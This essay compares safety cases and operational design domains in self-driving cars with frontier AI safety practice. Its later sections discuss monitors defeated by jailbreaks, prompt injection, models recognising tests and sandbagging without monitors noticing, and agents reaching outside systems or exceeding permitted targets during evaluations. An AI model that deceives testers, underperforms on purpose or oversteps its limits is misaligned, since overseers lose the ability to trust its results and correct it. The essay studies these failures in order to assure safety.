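Waymo set out its approach before these rules existed, in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from ISO 26262, which treats a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. The safety case's top claim covers Waymo's whole ride service, including remote assistance and maintenance, because a well-driven car can still harm someone if a depot worker leaves a sensor dirty.

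Waymo's "Building a Credible Case for Safety" divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives. In-service operational hazards come from everything around the car, such as a stranger getting into it.

Five questions help find gaps in the evidence on behavioural hazards. How severe could the harm be? Did the car start the conflict or respond to it? Does the evidence concern obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions? Is the system working normally or in a degraded state? Does the measure apply to single events or only to averages? Asking whether the car started the conflict reveals a gap in Waymo's NIEON tests, which leave out conflicts that the car starts, so another test has to cover those.

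That paper described a method and contained no results. Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) listed the 12 criteria that Waymo applies to each release. Six of them show how Waymo uses the kinds of evidence described in earlier sections.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and injuries in simulated conflicts, compared with a reference driver such as NIEON |
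| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, estimated from real and simulated events, compared with an adjusted human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops and stranded cars, compared with target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scores on sets of scenarios, and the rate of violations in driving |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones still turn up |
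| Field safety | New hazards in service, with the power to suspend all or part of it |

The other six cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, vulnerable road users, software bugs and the tracking of unresolved risks.

A named owner reports on each method. A committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can approve a release only for some weather conditions, introduce it gradually, and cap its mileage in each city. The cap limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. If serious injuries might be as frequent as one per 10 million miles, a cap of 2 million miles keeps the expected number to at most 0.2.

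Combining the criteria still requires judgement. Favarò and colleagues say a single figure for total risk isn't currently achievable, and that no criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. Good scores on every criterion also give less assurance than they may seem to. If 12 claims each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 12 were true would be 54%.

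Outsiders can't check the judgement, because the paper leaves out the numerical targets. The recall over stopped school buses shows why this matters, since compliance with traffic rules is one of the 12 criteria. Waymo hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether the targets were too loose, the tests missed the behaviour, or the updated software failed in ways that testing didn't reveal.

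### A driverless tractor in a port yard

Suppose a port wants to run 20 driverless tractors on a one-mile loop between a quay crane and the container stacks. The figures in this example are invented. The top claim of the port's safety case is that, within their operational design domain (ODD), the tractors pose no unreasonable risk to people on foot in the yard.

The ODD includes the concrete loop and its marked crossings. The port keeps the ground around each crossing clear, so the sensors can see, from at least 8 metres away, anyone about to step out. The tractors may work by day or under floodlights, in rain up to 10 mm an hour, and never on ice. They share the loop with manned tractors, cranes and people on foot, and drive at no more than 10 mph.

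The port bases its acceptance criterion on its own record with manned tractors. They drove 10 million miles there, during which people stepped out in front of them 1,000 times and five were injured, or one injury per 2 million miles. The driverless tractors will cover 365,000 miles a year in total, and manned tractors would injure about 0.18 people on average over that distance. A first year without injuries would therefore provide almost no evidence of safety, so the port has to base its argument on the hazards.

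| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps out at a crossing (no fault) | The tractor detects the person and stops within 8 metres | Braking tests; 3,000 varied encounters with people and dummies, without a miss |
| Half the braking force fails (a fault) | The tractor slows to 5 mph and drives to the workshop | Engineers disable each brake circuit in turn on a closed track |
| Rain passes the limit (leaving the ODD) | The tractor detects this and parks in the next marked bay, or stops in its lane if it can't reach one | Comparison of tractor and gauge readings over a winter; parking trials in heavy rain |

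The speed limit comes from the stopping formula used earlier. With a half-second reaction time, a tractor at 10 mph stops in 5.6 metres on dry concrete, where it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and in 7.2 metres on wet concrete, where it brakes at 2. At 15 mph it would need over 14 metres in the wet. If half the braking force fails, even 10 mph is too fast, because a wet stop takes about 12 metres. With the same fault, a wet stop from 5 mph takes 3.6 metres.

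Under the zero-failure formula, 3,000 encounters without a miss show with 95% confidence that the tractor misses at most about one person in 1,000. If people step out in front of it once every 10,000 miles, as they did with manned tractors, the injury rate from this hazard is at most about one per 10 million miles, a fifth of the manned rate. Five injuries are too few to estimate the manned rate precisely, but even the low end of its 95% interval, about 1.6 per 10 million miles, is above that limit.

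The 1,000 step-outs happened with drivers in the cabs. Workers who find that the driverless tractors always stop may start to cross whenever it suits them, and nobody can test this fully before launch. If they step out five times as often, the bound on the injury rate rises to one per 2 million miles, and the driverless tractors are no longer proven safer than manned ones.

The port can watch for a rise in step-outs afterwards. The fleet drives 30,000 miles in 30 days, so the safety case predicts about three step-outs in that time. Suppose the port agrees in advance to slow the fleet and reopen the case if it counts eight or more. At the old rate, chance alone would trigger this about 1% of the time, while a rate five times as high would trigger it 98% of the time. Waiting for an injury would be far slower, because at the manned rate the fleet would injure someone about once in five and a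 half years.

A complete safety case would cover many more hazards, including collisions with manned tractors, falling containers and attacks on the control network.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of the method. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares it with other ways of certifying dangerous systems, which require very different evidence. Her main objection is confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In the port, whoever writes the first claim has 3,000 clean encounters to cite and no particular reason to ask whether workers will change their habits.

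The usual example of the danger of relying on safety cases is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and criticised a "culture of paper safety", in which documents replaced real precautions.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the objections, including the idea that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 exchange among safety engineers, was less convinced. He knew companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors, and saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. One person's experience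 and one accident, the Nimrod, don't show how often each method approves something dangerous.

Independent assessment is the most common remedy. Waymo has its safety case written by people who didn't develop the methods it describes, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they all work within the company. Outside assessors can also have ties to the projects they assess, as TRL did in StreetWise and BSI did in Project Endeavour.

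A second remedy is to write the counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the case. The doubt about the workers' habits is one, and listing it obliges the port to answer it or admit that it can't. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, which makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. The people writing the case can list only the doubts that occur to them, so it helps to have an outsider add some.

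Safety performance indicators, such as the port's count of step-outs, depend less on what the case's writers imagined, because they can show after launch that the case is wrong. They work only if they track danger. The European Commission tested two candidates on an American collection of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing, and 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Crashes are so rare that most of the short gaps the distance indicator flags will still be harmless, so it is better suited to detecting a change across a fleet than to judging one event. The recordings are also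 of human drivers, so a company would have to check that a short gap is as dangerous when its own software is driving.

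## What frontier AI safety took from self-driving and safety engineering

Developers of frontier models have also taken up the safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The main papers on safety cases for frontier AI mostly cite nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence, although Waymo had published its own method in 2023. Self-driving had more influence through the operational design domain (ODD), the levels of automation and a few people who worked in both fields.

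### How safety cases reached frontier models

Two papers from 2024 largely introduced the idea of a safety case to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report that two prominent international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, rely on those papers to define the term.

The first was *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), which sorts the possible arguments into four types. An inability argument is that an AI system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A control argument is that restrictions such as monitoring would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't, and a deference argument relies on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe. In these terms, the safety case for the StreetWise trial was a control argument, because it depended on the safety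 driver. Any car on a public road can kill someone, so the case for a driverless one has to be mostly a trustworthiness argument.

Clymer and colleagues draw almost entirely on sources older than self-driving. They take the safety case from a review of six British industries, a table for weighing likelihood against severity from civil aviation, and published assessment principles from the British nuclear regulator. After the Nimrod accident, the official review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read both a safety case and a risk case, with outside experts writing the risk case, and they suggest the American drug regulator's public advisory meetings as a model for the debate. They cite no work on self-driving and mention ordinary cars only as illustrations, for instance of how independent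 brakes protect a driver when one cable snaps.

The brake example matters for AI systems because copies of a model, and models with similar training, can fail together. Suppose an AI agent attempts something dangerous in one task in 10,000, and each of two monitoring models misses 1% of these attempts. If the monitors' failures are independent, an attempt gets past both about once in 100 million tasks. But suppose that once in a million tasks, a user also enters a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safety training) that works on the agent and both monitors. Jailbreaks then account for about 99% of the risk, so making either monitor better at catching ordinary attempts would barely help.

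Clymer and colleagues model their procedure on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. A year earlier, Khlaaf (2023) had argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this technique doesn't suit AI. It was developed for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails systematically because of its design. It also misses failures that arise when working parts interact. Clymer and colleagues address the objection about interactions by adding a separate step for those between AI systems. The objection about systematic failure still applies to any probability that a developer assigns to a single model's failure.

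They are cautious about such probabilities themselves. If each of *n* AI systems has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is the same arithmetic as in RAND's zero-failure formula. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because a company would react to a failed attempt. If it shuts everything down as soon as it catches one, the risk, given that attempts occur, is roughly

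*P*(succeeds)/(*P*(succeeds) + *P*(caught)).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the company has a 30% chance of catching it, the chance that the AI system succeeds before it is caught is about 3%. The system may also learn from attempts that fail unnoticed, which complicates the calculation. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest giving it some practice attempts before testing it.

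### What the second paper cites from driving

The second paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), does draw on self-driving. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, who wrote it, were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began in Oxford. The table shows where they found some of their main ideas.

| Idea | Field they cite |
|---|---|
| Definition of a safety case | British defence |
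| Three ways to argue that risk is acceptable: estimate it, compare with another system, or follow guidelines | European rail |
| Separate targets for separate risks, and a regulator who comments on early drafts | Nuclear power |
| Use by a company to make decisions, manage risk and build trust | Aerospace, and Waymo |
| "At least as safe as a human driver" as an example of a comparative target | Self-driving |
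| Measurements after launch that test the claims in the case | Self-driving |

Buhl and colleagues cite Waymo's 2023 paper to show that developers of autonomous vehicles already use safety cases, though they note that there is little empirical evidence from any industry on how well safety cases work. Their other source on driving is Philip Koopman's 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They also cite a 2023 document from UL, the organisation behind the UL 4600 standard for autonomous products, for guidance on writing and reviewing safety cases.

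The last row of the table is the most practical contribution from driving. Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with making a weapon. After launch it audits 1,000 such requests and finds that 25 got through, when a 99% block rate would let through about 10. If the filter really blocked 99%, the chance of 25 or more getting through would be below 1 in 10,000, so the company should reopen its safety case. The auditors have to find the requests without relying on the filter, or they will overlook the ones it missed.

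Buhl and colleagues also give an example of a numerical target, a probability below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. They expect early safety cases to use broad qualitative targets, or limits on what a model can do, instead of direct measurements of risk.

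### From published templates to company practice

The AI Security Institute's research drew on the same mixture of fields. Two of its staff, Geoffrey Irving and Benjamin Hilton, helped to write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how to argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The paper identifies ways that a model could help an attacker, turns each into a test task, and connects the test results to the claim about risk. Its references cover nuclear power, air traffic control and aviation, as well as a 2021 set of safety case templates for autonomous systems. Robin Bloomfield led that 2021 work and Khlaaf was a co-author. Bloomfield also commented on the cyber template and helped to develop Assurance 2.0, a method that other researchers applied to self-driving.

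An inability argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, so the company couldn't make that argument for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned run while it gathered what it called "more evidence of alignment", the sort of evidence a trustworthiness argument needs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applied the safety case to training itself. Both 2024 papers had suggested that a safety case could inform decisions about training as well as release.

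Other companies have used the idea under different names. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to writing an "affirmative case" that names the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* summarises this commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York doubt that frontier AI researchers have borrowed enough. They find that safety cases for AI alignment differ significantly from established practice, although their writers use the same term and justify it by its record in other industries. Habli, one of the three, also co-wrote the review of six industries that Clymer and colleagues cite. The criticism is fair, because a good record for safety cases in the nuclear industry supports a frontier developer's case only to the extent that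 the developer works in a similar way.

### The operational design domain leaves the road

The ODD is a clearer case of borrowing. Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, took it explicitly from automated driving in 2023. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in rain, and she argued that the same applies to a language model. Without a stated domain, a general-purpose model has too many uses, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to assess.

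Her version replaces roads and weather with five categories:

- the application, with 17 examples such as law, finance and human health
- the people involved, including users, those whose data the system uses and anyone meant to supervise it
- the routes by which harm could arise, such as training data, the model or its interface
- protected characteristics such as age, disability and language
- assets such as data, money and computing power

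Developers then assess the risks of each intended use separately. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters for family doctors would learn almost nothing from an assessment of the same model for writing marketing copy. In the hospital's case, the application is human health, the doctor is the user and the patient is the subject. The model could cause harm by leaving out an allergy that a letter mentions only in passing, and the risk may be higher if the letter is in a language the model handles poorly. The assessors rate how likely this omission is and how badly it could hurt someone, then combine the two ratings.

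Khlaaf uses the concept from car engineering in a risk assessment whose rating method comes from MIL-STD-882E, an American military standard that earlier work had adapted to language models. To justify using the concept, she points to aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic aircraft.

The list describes operating limits much more loosely than an ODD for a car. "Human health" covers both a reminder to drink water and a dose of chemotherapy. An ODD for a car has the same problem if it allows "rain" without a limit on how heavy it is. The hospital would have to add its own limits, such as adult patients, letters in English and a doctor who reads the original.

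Trail of Bits brought the idea to a US government consultation. Its submission, *ToB NTIA Comments*, cites Khlaaf's paper alongside a federal framework for testing automated driving systems. In Europe, Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses the ODD to assess whether systems meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The ODD has also reached aviation, where much of safety engineering came from. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines ODDs for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Its method starts from the data a system may encounter, whereas developers of self-driving cars start from scenarios.

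### Levels of autonomy for AI

The SAE levels have influenced frontier AI too. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind hope their scale will give people a common language, as the levels of driving automation did. They rate a system's performance and generality, and also describe six levels of autonomy, the same number as SAE. These run from "no AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. A highly capable model doesn't have to work at a high level of autonomy, just as the driver of a Level 4 car might prefer to steer.

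Numbered levels are older than self-driving. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978 for people who operate undersea vehicles remotely. AI researchers took from SAE the example of a scale that engineers, companies and regulators all use.

AI researchers who borrowed autonomy levels from self-driving have not always borrowed the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington proposed five levels for AI agents, defined by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the environment the agent works in. That makes the scale easy to apply, but an agent that asks for approval before risky steps has the same level in a practice folder as in a bank's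 payment system. A Level 4 car has a stated domain as well as a level, and a reader needs both to judge the risk.

The approver's job also resembles that of a Level 3 driver, the weakest point on the SAE scale. A person who approves 100 harmless requests a day may not read the next one carefully.

### People who worked on both

Some ideas also went from AI safety to self-driving research. In 2016 Amodei, Olah and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research problems. A year later, McAllister, Gal and colleagues, then mostly at the University of Cambridge, wrote *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose title clearly echoes the earlier one. The 2017 paper proposed passing uncertainty from one module of a driving stack to the next. One co-author, Alex Kendall, co-founded Wayve that year.

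Yarin Gal moved to Oxford, and in 2023 became research director of the government taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. In 2024 he and his Oxford colleagues Farquhar, Kossen and Kuhn published a way to detect when a language model is making up an answer. They ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. If nine answers in ten agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.47 bits, the same figure that Grimmett and colleagues' formula gives for a detector that is 90% sure. If all ten differ, it is 3.3 bits. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error, a limit it shares with introspection in cars. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty, so the shared formula doesn't show that Gal's group took the method from the Oxford robotics work.

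A larger group of people from self-driving signed *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and 23 others published in *Science* in 2024. At least four of them had worked on driving:

- Philip Torr of Oxford advised FiveAI.
- Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye and led the work on its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules.
- Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how self-driving cars and human drivers influence each other, and worked at Waymo. In 2024 she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.
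- Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu while it built up its self-driving business.

The paper asks frontier developers to make safety cases and cites aviation, medical devices and defence software as precedents. It doesn't use cars as an example, although some of its authors had experience of self-driving. Their signatures show that they thought the risks were serious, and they may have influenced the text, but the paper doesn't cite their work on driving as a source for the proposal.

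Of the three Oxford-linked companies, FiveAI has the clearest connection to frontier safety, through the study of safety fine-tuning by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania with Torr's group. Dokania, at least, did not leave driving to do this work. Feryal Behbahani of Latent Logic, lead author on the Purmerend roundabout study, later moved to DeepMind, a frontier AI company, though not specifically into safety. She has worked there on reinforcement learning.

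### Similar methods with no shown link

Developers of AI agents now test them with simulated users, much as developers of self-driving cars use simulated road users. In τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024, one language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging an item, and the model being tested plays the shop's or airline's agent. The agent has to follow a written policy and can change a database of orders. The software then checks whether the database is in the correct state. GPT-4o, among the strongest models of the time, completed fewer than half the tasks on average, and succeeded in all eight attempts at a retail task less than a quarter of the time.

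This is a closed-loop test, because the customer's next message depends on what the agent did. Agent developers had their own reason to build it, since a recorded conversation can't be used once the agent gives a different reply. The resemblance to driving therefore isn't evidence of borrowing, but it does suggest which mistakes to look for. A simulated customer based on a model trained to be helpful may be too patient, like simulated cars that always brake in time when the planner cuts in. Researchers can check this by comparing simulated customers with real ones, as Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge does for traffic.

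Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to play users and imitate software tools to provoke bad behaviour from another. This is falsification, like steering a simulated car into the path of the self-driving car being tested. Because the tests are designed to cause failures, the share that end badly doesn't show how often real users would see the same behaviour.

OpenAI has also turned failures in use into tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that took unwanted actions during limited internal use, which existing tests hadn't predicted. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. OpenAI reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. Koopman and colleagues wanted to use road trials in the same way. OpenAI also wants its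 tests to match the range and length of real tasks, the same demand safety engineers make of *p*, the model of ordinary traffic.

AI safety took incident reporting from aviation. In 2020, when Sean McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, he gave aviation's accident records as his model. Governments have since made some reporting mandatory. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. This rule resembles the federal order on automated cars, and neither makes companies report how much people use their systems, so the reports alone can't give a rate of incidents.

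## Bounded driving tasks and general-purpose models: where the methods part

The methods for showing that a self-driving car is safe rely on five assumptions: engineers can list the task and its conditions, harm can be counted and compared with the harm human drivers cause, tests resemble real use, a car being tested stays on its test site, and the car has only the abilities its engineers designed. These assumptions hold fairly well for a self-driving taxi in Phoenix. All five hold less well for frontier models, though to different degrees, and a developer can make some of them hold better by narrowing what a model is used for.

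### An operating domain for a chatbot or an agent

Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that an operational design domain (ODD) rests on human understanding of how conditions vary. People have that understanding for roads because they have driven in rain and fog, but they have much less of it for language models. A string of characters that looks meaningless to a person can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and nobody would think to list such strings as conditions. An ODD for a public chatbot would also have to cover every subject, language and purpose a user might bring to it.

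A software agent is easier to confine because it acts through tools that its owner chooses. For example, an online shop that uses an agent to handle refunds might set these limits.

| Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The agent sees only the orders of the customer who has logged in | Database permissions |
| It refunds at most £50 at a time, to the card that paid | The payment system |
| It makes at most 200 refunds a day | A counter |
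| It discusses only orders and deliveries | Another learned model, which can err |
| Customers tell the truth about missing parcels | Nothing |

The payment system and the counter cap the loss from refunds at £10,000 a day, however badly the model behaves, as long as the agent has no other route into the shop's systems. These limits are firmer than a car's, because rain can start mid-journey but a payment system with a £50 limit will not approve a £51 refund. The limit on subjects is weaker, since it depends on a model's judgement of what a conversation is about. An agent with a web browser and a command line has hardly any limits on its domain, because it can use those two tools to reach almost everything else.

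*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a separate operational design domain (ODD) layer for agents built on language models. A monitor estimates the current situation, and a fixed rule then determines whether the agent's plan may go ahead or must be cut back. The domain covers what is permitted as well as what is physically possible, so a hospital robot that can navigate a crowded corridor may still have to avoid it at certain hours. Outside the domain, none of the later guarantees hold. The same estimate always produces the same result, which makes the layer easy to audit, but a wrong estimate will produce the same wrong result every time.

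Limits on tools do little for a chatbot that only outputs text, since the text itself may cause the harm. A developer can instead limit access by user. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The effectiveness of this measure is limited by how accurately users are flagged.

### Crashes per mile and harm from misuse

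Waymo bases its safety claim on a comparison of its injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A similar rate for misuse of a general-purpose model is hard to calculate because both the harm and the exposure are hard to measure. Miles driven on the same street are much alike, but a single conversation with a capable attacker may matter more than a billion others. The harm may happen months later in another country, after many steps that didn't involve the model, and the attacker has good reason to hide the model's role.

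The worst harms are also too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting them. Suppose a model doubled the chance of a very large attack from 1% to 2% a year. The probability of ten years without an attack would be 90% at the lower risk and 82% at the higher one, so ten years without an attack would be little evidence that the model had not raised the risk.

The comparison with people also changes, because an average person's conduct is no benchmark for a model that might help with a cyberattack. A tester needs to know what the attacker could have done without the model, using a search engine or an older one. Developers sometimes use another model as the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows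 no new worrying properties. That is a reasonable argument, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

Traditional safety engineering sets target failure rates, which may be one unsafe failure per million operations or lower. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare these targets with published tests in which tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Because a successful jailbreak may lead to a disaster or to nothing, depending on where the model is in use, they don't conclude that the models were unacceptable. They suggest counting how often a safeguard has to step in, which a company can measure well before anyone gets hurt. The port in the earlier example counted step-outs for the same reason.

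The ratio can be calculated again when a model is used for a narrow task. The hospital in the earlier example can count how many allergies its model leaves out of discharge letters and how many its junior doctors leave out.

### A thousand clean runs

If a developer runs an agent through 1,000 test tasks and it does nothing harmful, the zero-failure formula lets the developer rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3% (3.0 divided by 1,000). An agent that does a million tasks a day could still have about 3,000 harmful failures daily.

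Even the 0.3% holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones. In driving this is roughly true for weather and traffic, since fog forms regardless of which cars handle it badly. But a model's users can look for its failures. Suppose one phrasing makes the model misbehave and appears in one ordinary request in 10 million. A test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly miss it. If somebody posts the phrasing online, 10,000 people may use it the next day. The model is the same, but its failure has changed *p*, the distribution of situations it meets.

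Testers can respond by measuring resistance to an attacker instead of an average rate. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a test in which an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and adapts to the model's replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. The card also covers prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to redirect an agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks per query, up from 96.23% before, so failures fell to about an eighteenth. An attacker who made 1,000 such attacks would still expect about two to work, if the rate held for those attacks. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards it uses in service, so those results describe one layer of protection.

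### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason test results may not predict how a model behaves in use. A similar problem arose in cars. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and European regulators have since added tests on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

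*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included two researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to 12 models and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. A record's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. The researchers measured how well each model's scores separated tests from real use, on the scale used earlier for crash indicators, where 0.5 is guessing. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

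If the scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of the same width, a model with a score of 0.89 could label about 80% of tests correctly while mistaking about 20% of real use for a test. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it is in a test, so only about 200 of the 1,000 clean runs are informative. Those runs rule out only failure rates above 1.5% in situations that the model takes for real. Such situations make up about 80% of real use, so the overall rate could be as high as 1.2%, four times the naive figure. If the model recognised 99% of tests, about ten runs would be informative, and the developer could rule out only rates above about 26%.

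This bounds how badly a model could mislead its testers, but it is less clear whether models do mislead them. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also found the measurement easy to distort. Differences in which model had produced a record of real use accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores, and every model that judged the records rated those from Claude models as more like real use.

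How often models recognise, unprompted, that they are being tested varies widely with the test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some of its scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such thoughts rose from 20% to 80% during training, and a 2026 report that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about its graders after training aimed only at capabilities. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found the rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Its tests concerned how models respond to hints about a user's preferences, and these probably look less staged than a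 scenario that tempts a model to sabotage its owner.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reading a model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without their monitors noticing.

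The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. When researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its stated awareness of being tested, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is, since it may behave worse in a simulation after working out that its actions there have no consequences. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, which is the right response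 if the tester can't say how many of the runs were informative.

One remedy is to test models on real work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour as they had for the previous model. A simpler method takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that these conversations keep traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies, even after they replaced the last nine messages. The method also shares a weakness with recorded drives, because the user's earlier messages respond to a different model.

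### Leaving the test site

When FiveAI tested a car at Millbrook, physical barriers kept it on the site whatever its software decided. Tests of software agents have no such barriers. Several laboratories reported that their agents reached outside systems during evaluations in 2026.

Testing therefore needs its own safety case, as trials on British roads do. OpenAI says it now isolates Astra more strictly, monitors its complete records and pages people who can stop a task. Those people resemble safety drivers, but they must first find out what an agent has done, while a safety driver is already watching the road when the car makes a mistake.

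OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the previous model did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that Astra never did. The page's summary doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, the zero-failure formula would still allow a failure rate of up to 3%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI amended it to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

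### Capability thresholds and hazard analysis

A port tractor's engineers know its mass, its top speed and every command it can be given. Khlaaf points out that a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Developers discover a frontier model's abilities by testing it after training, and sometimes discover more when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

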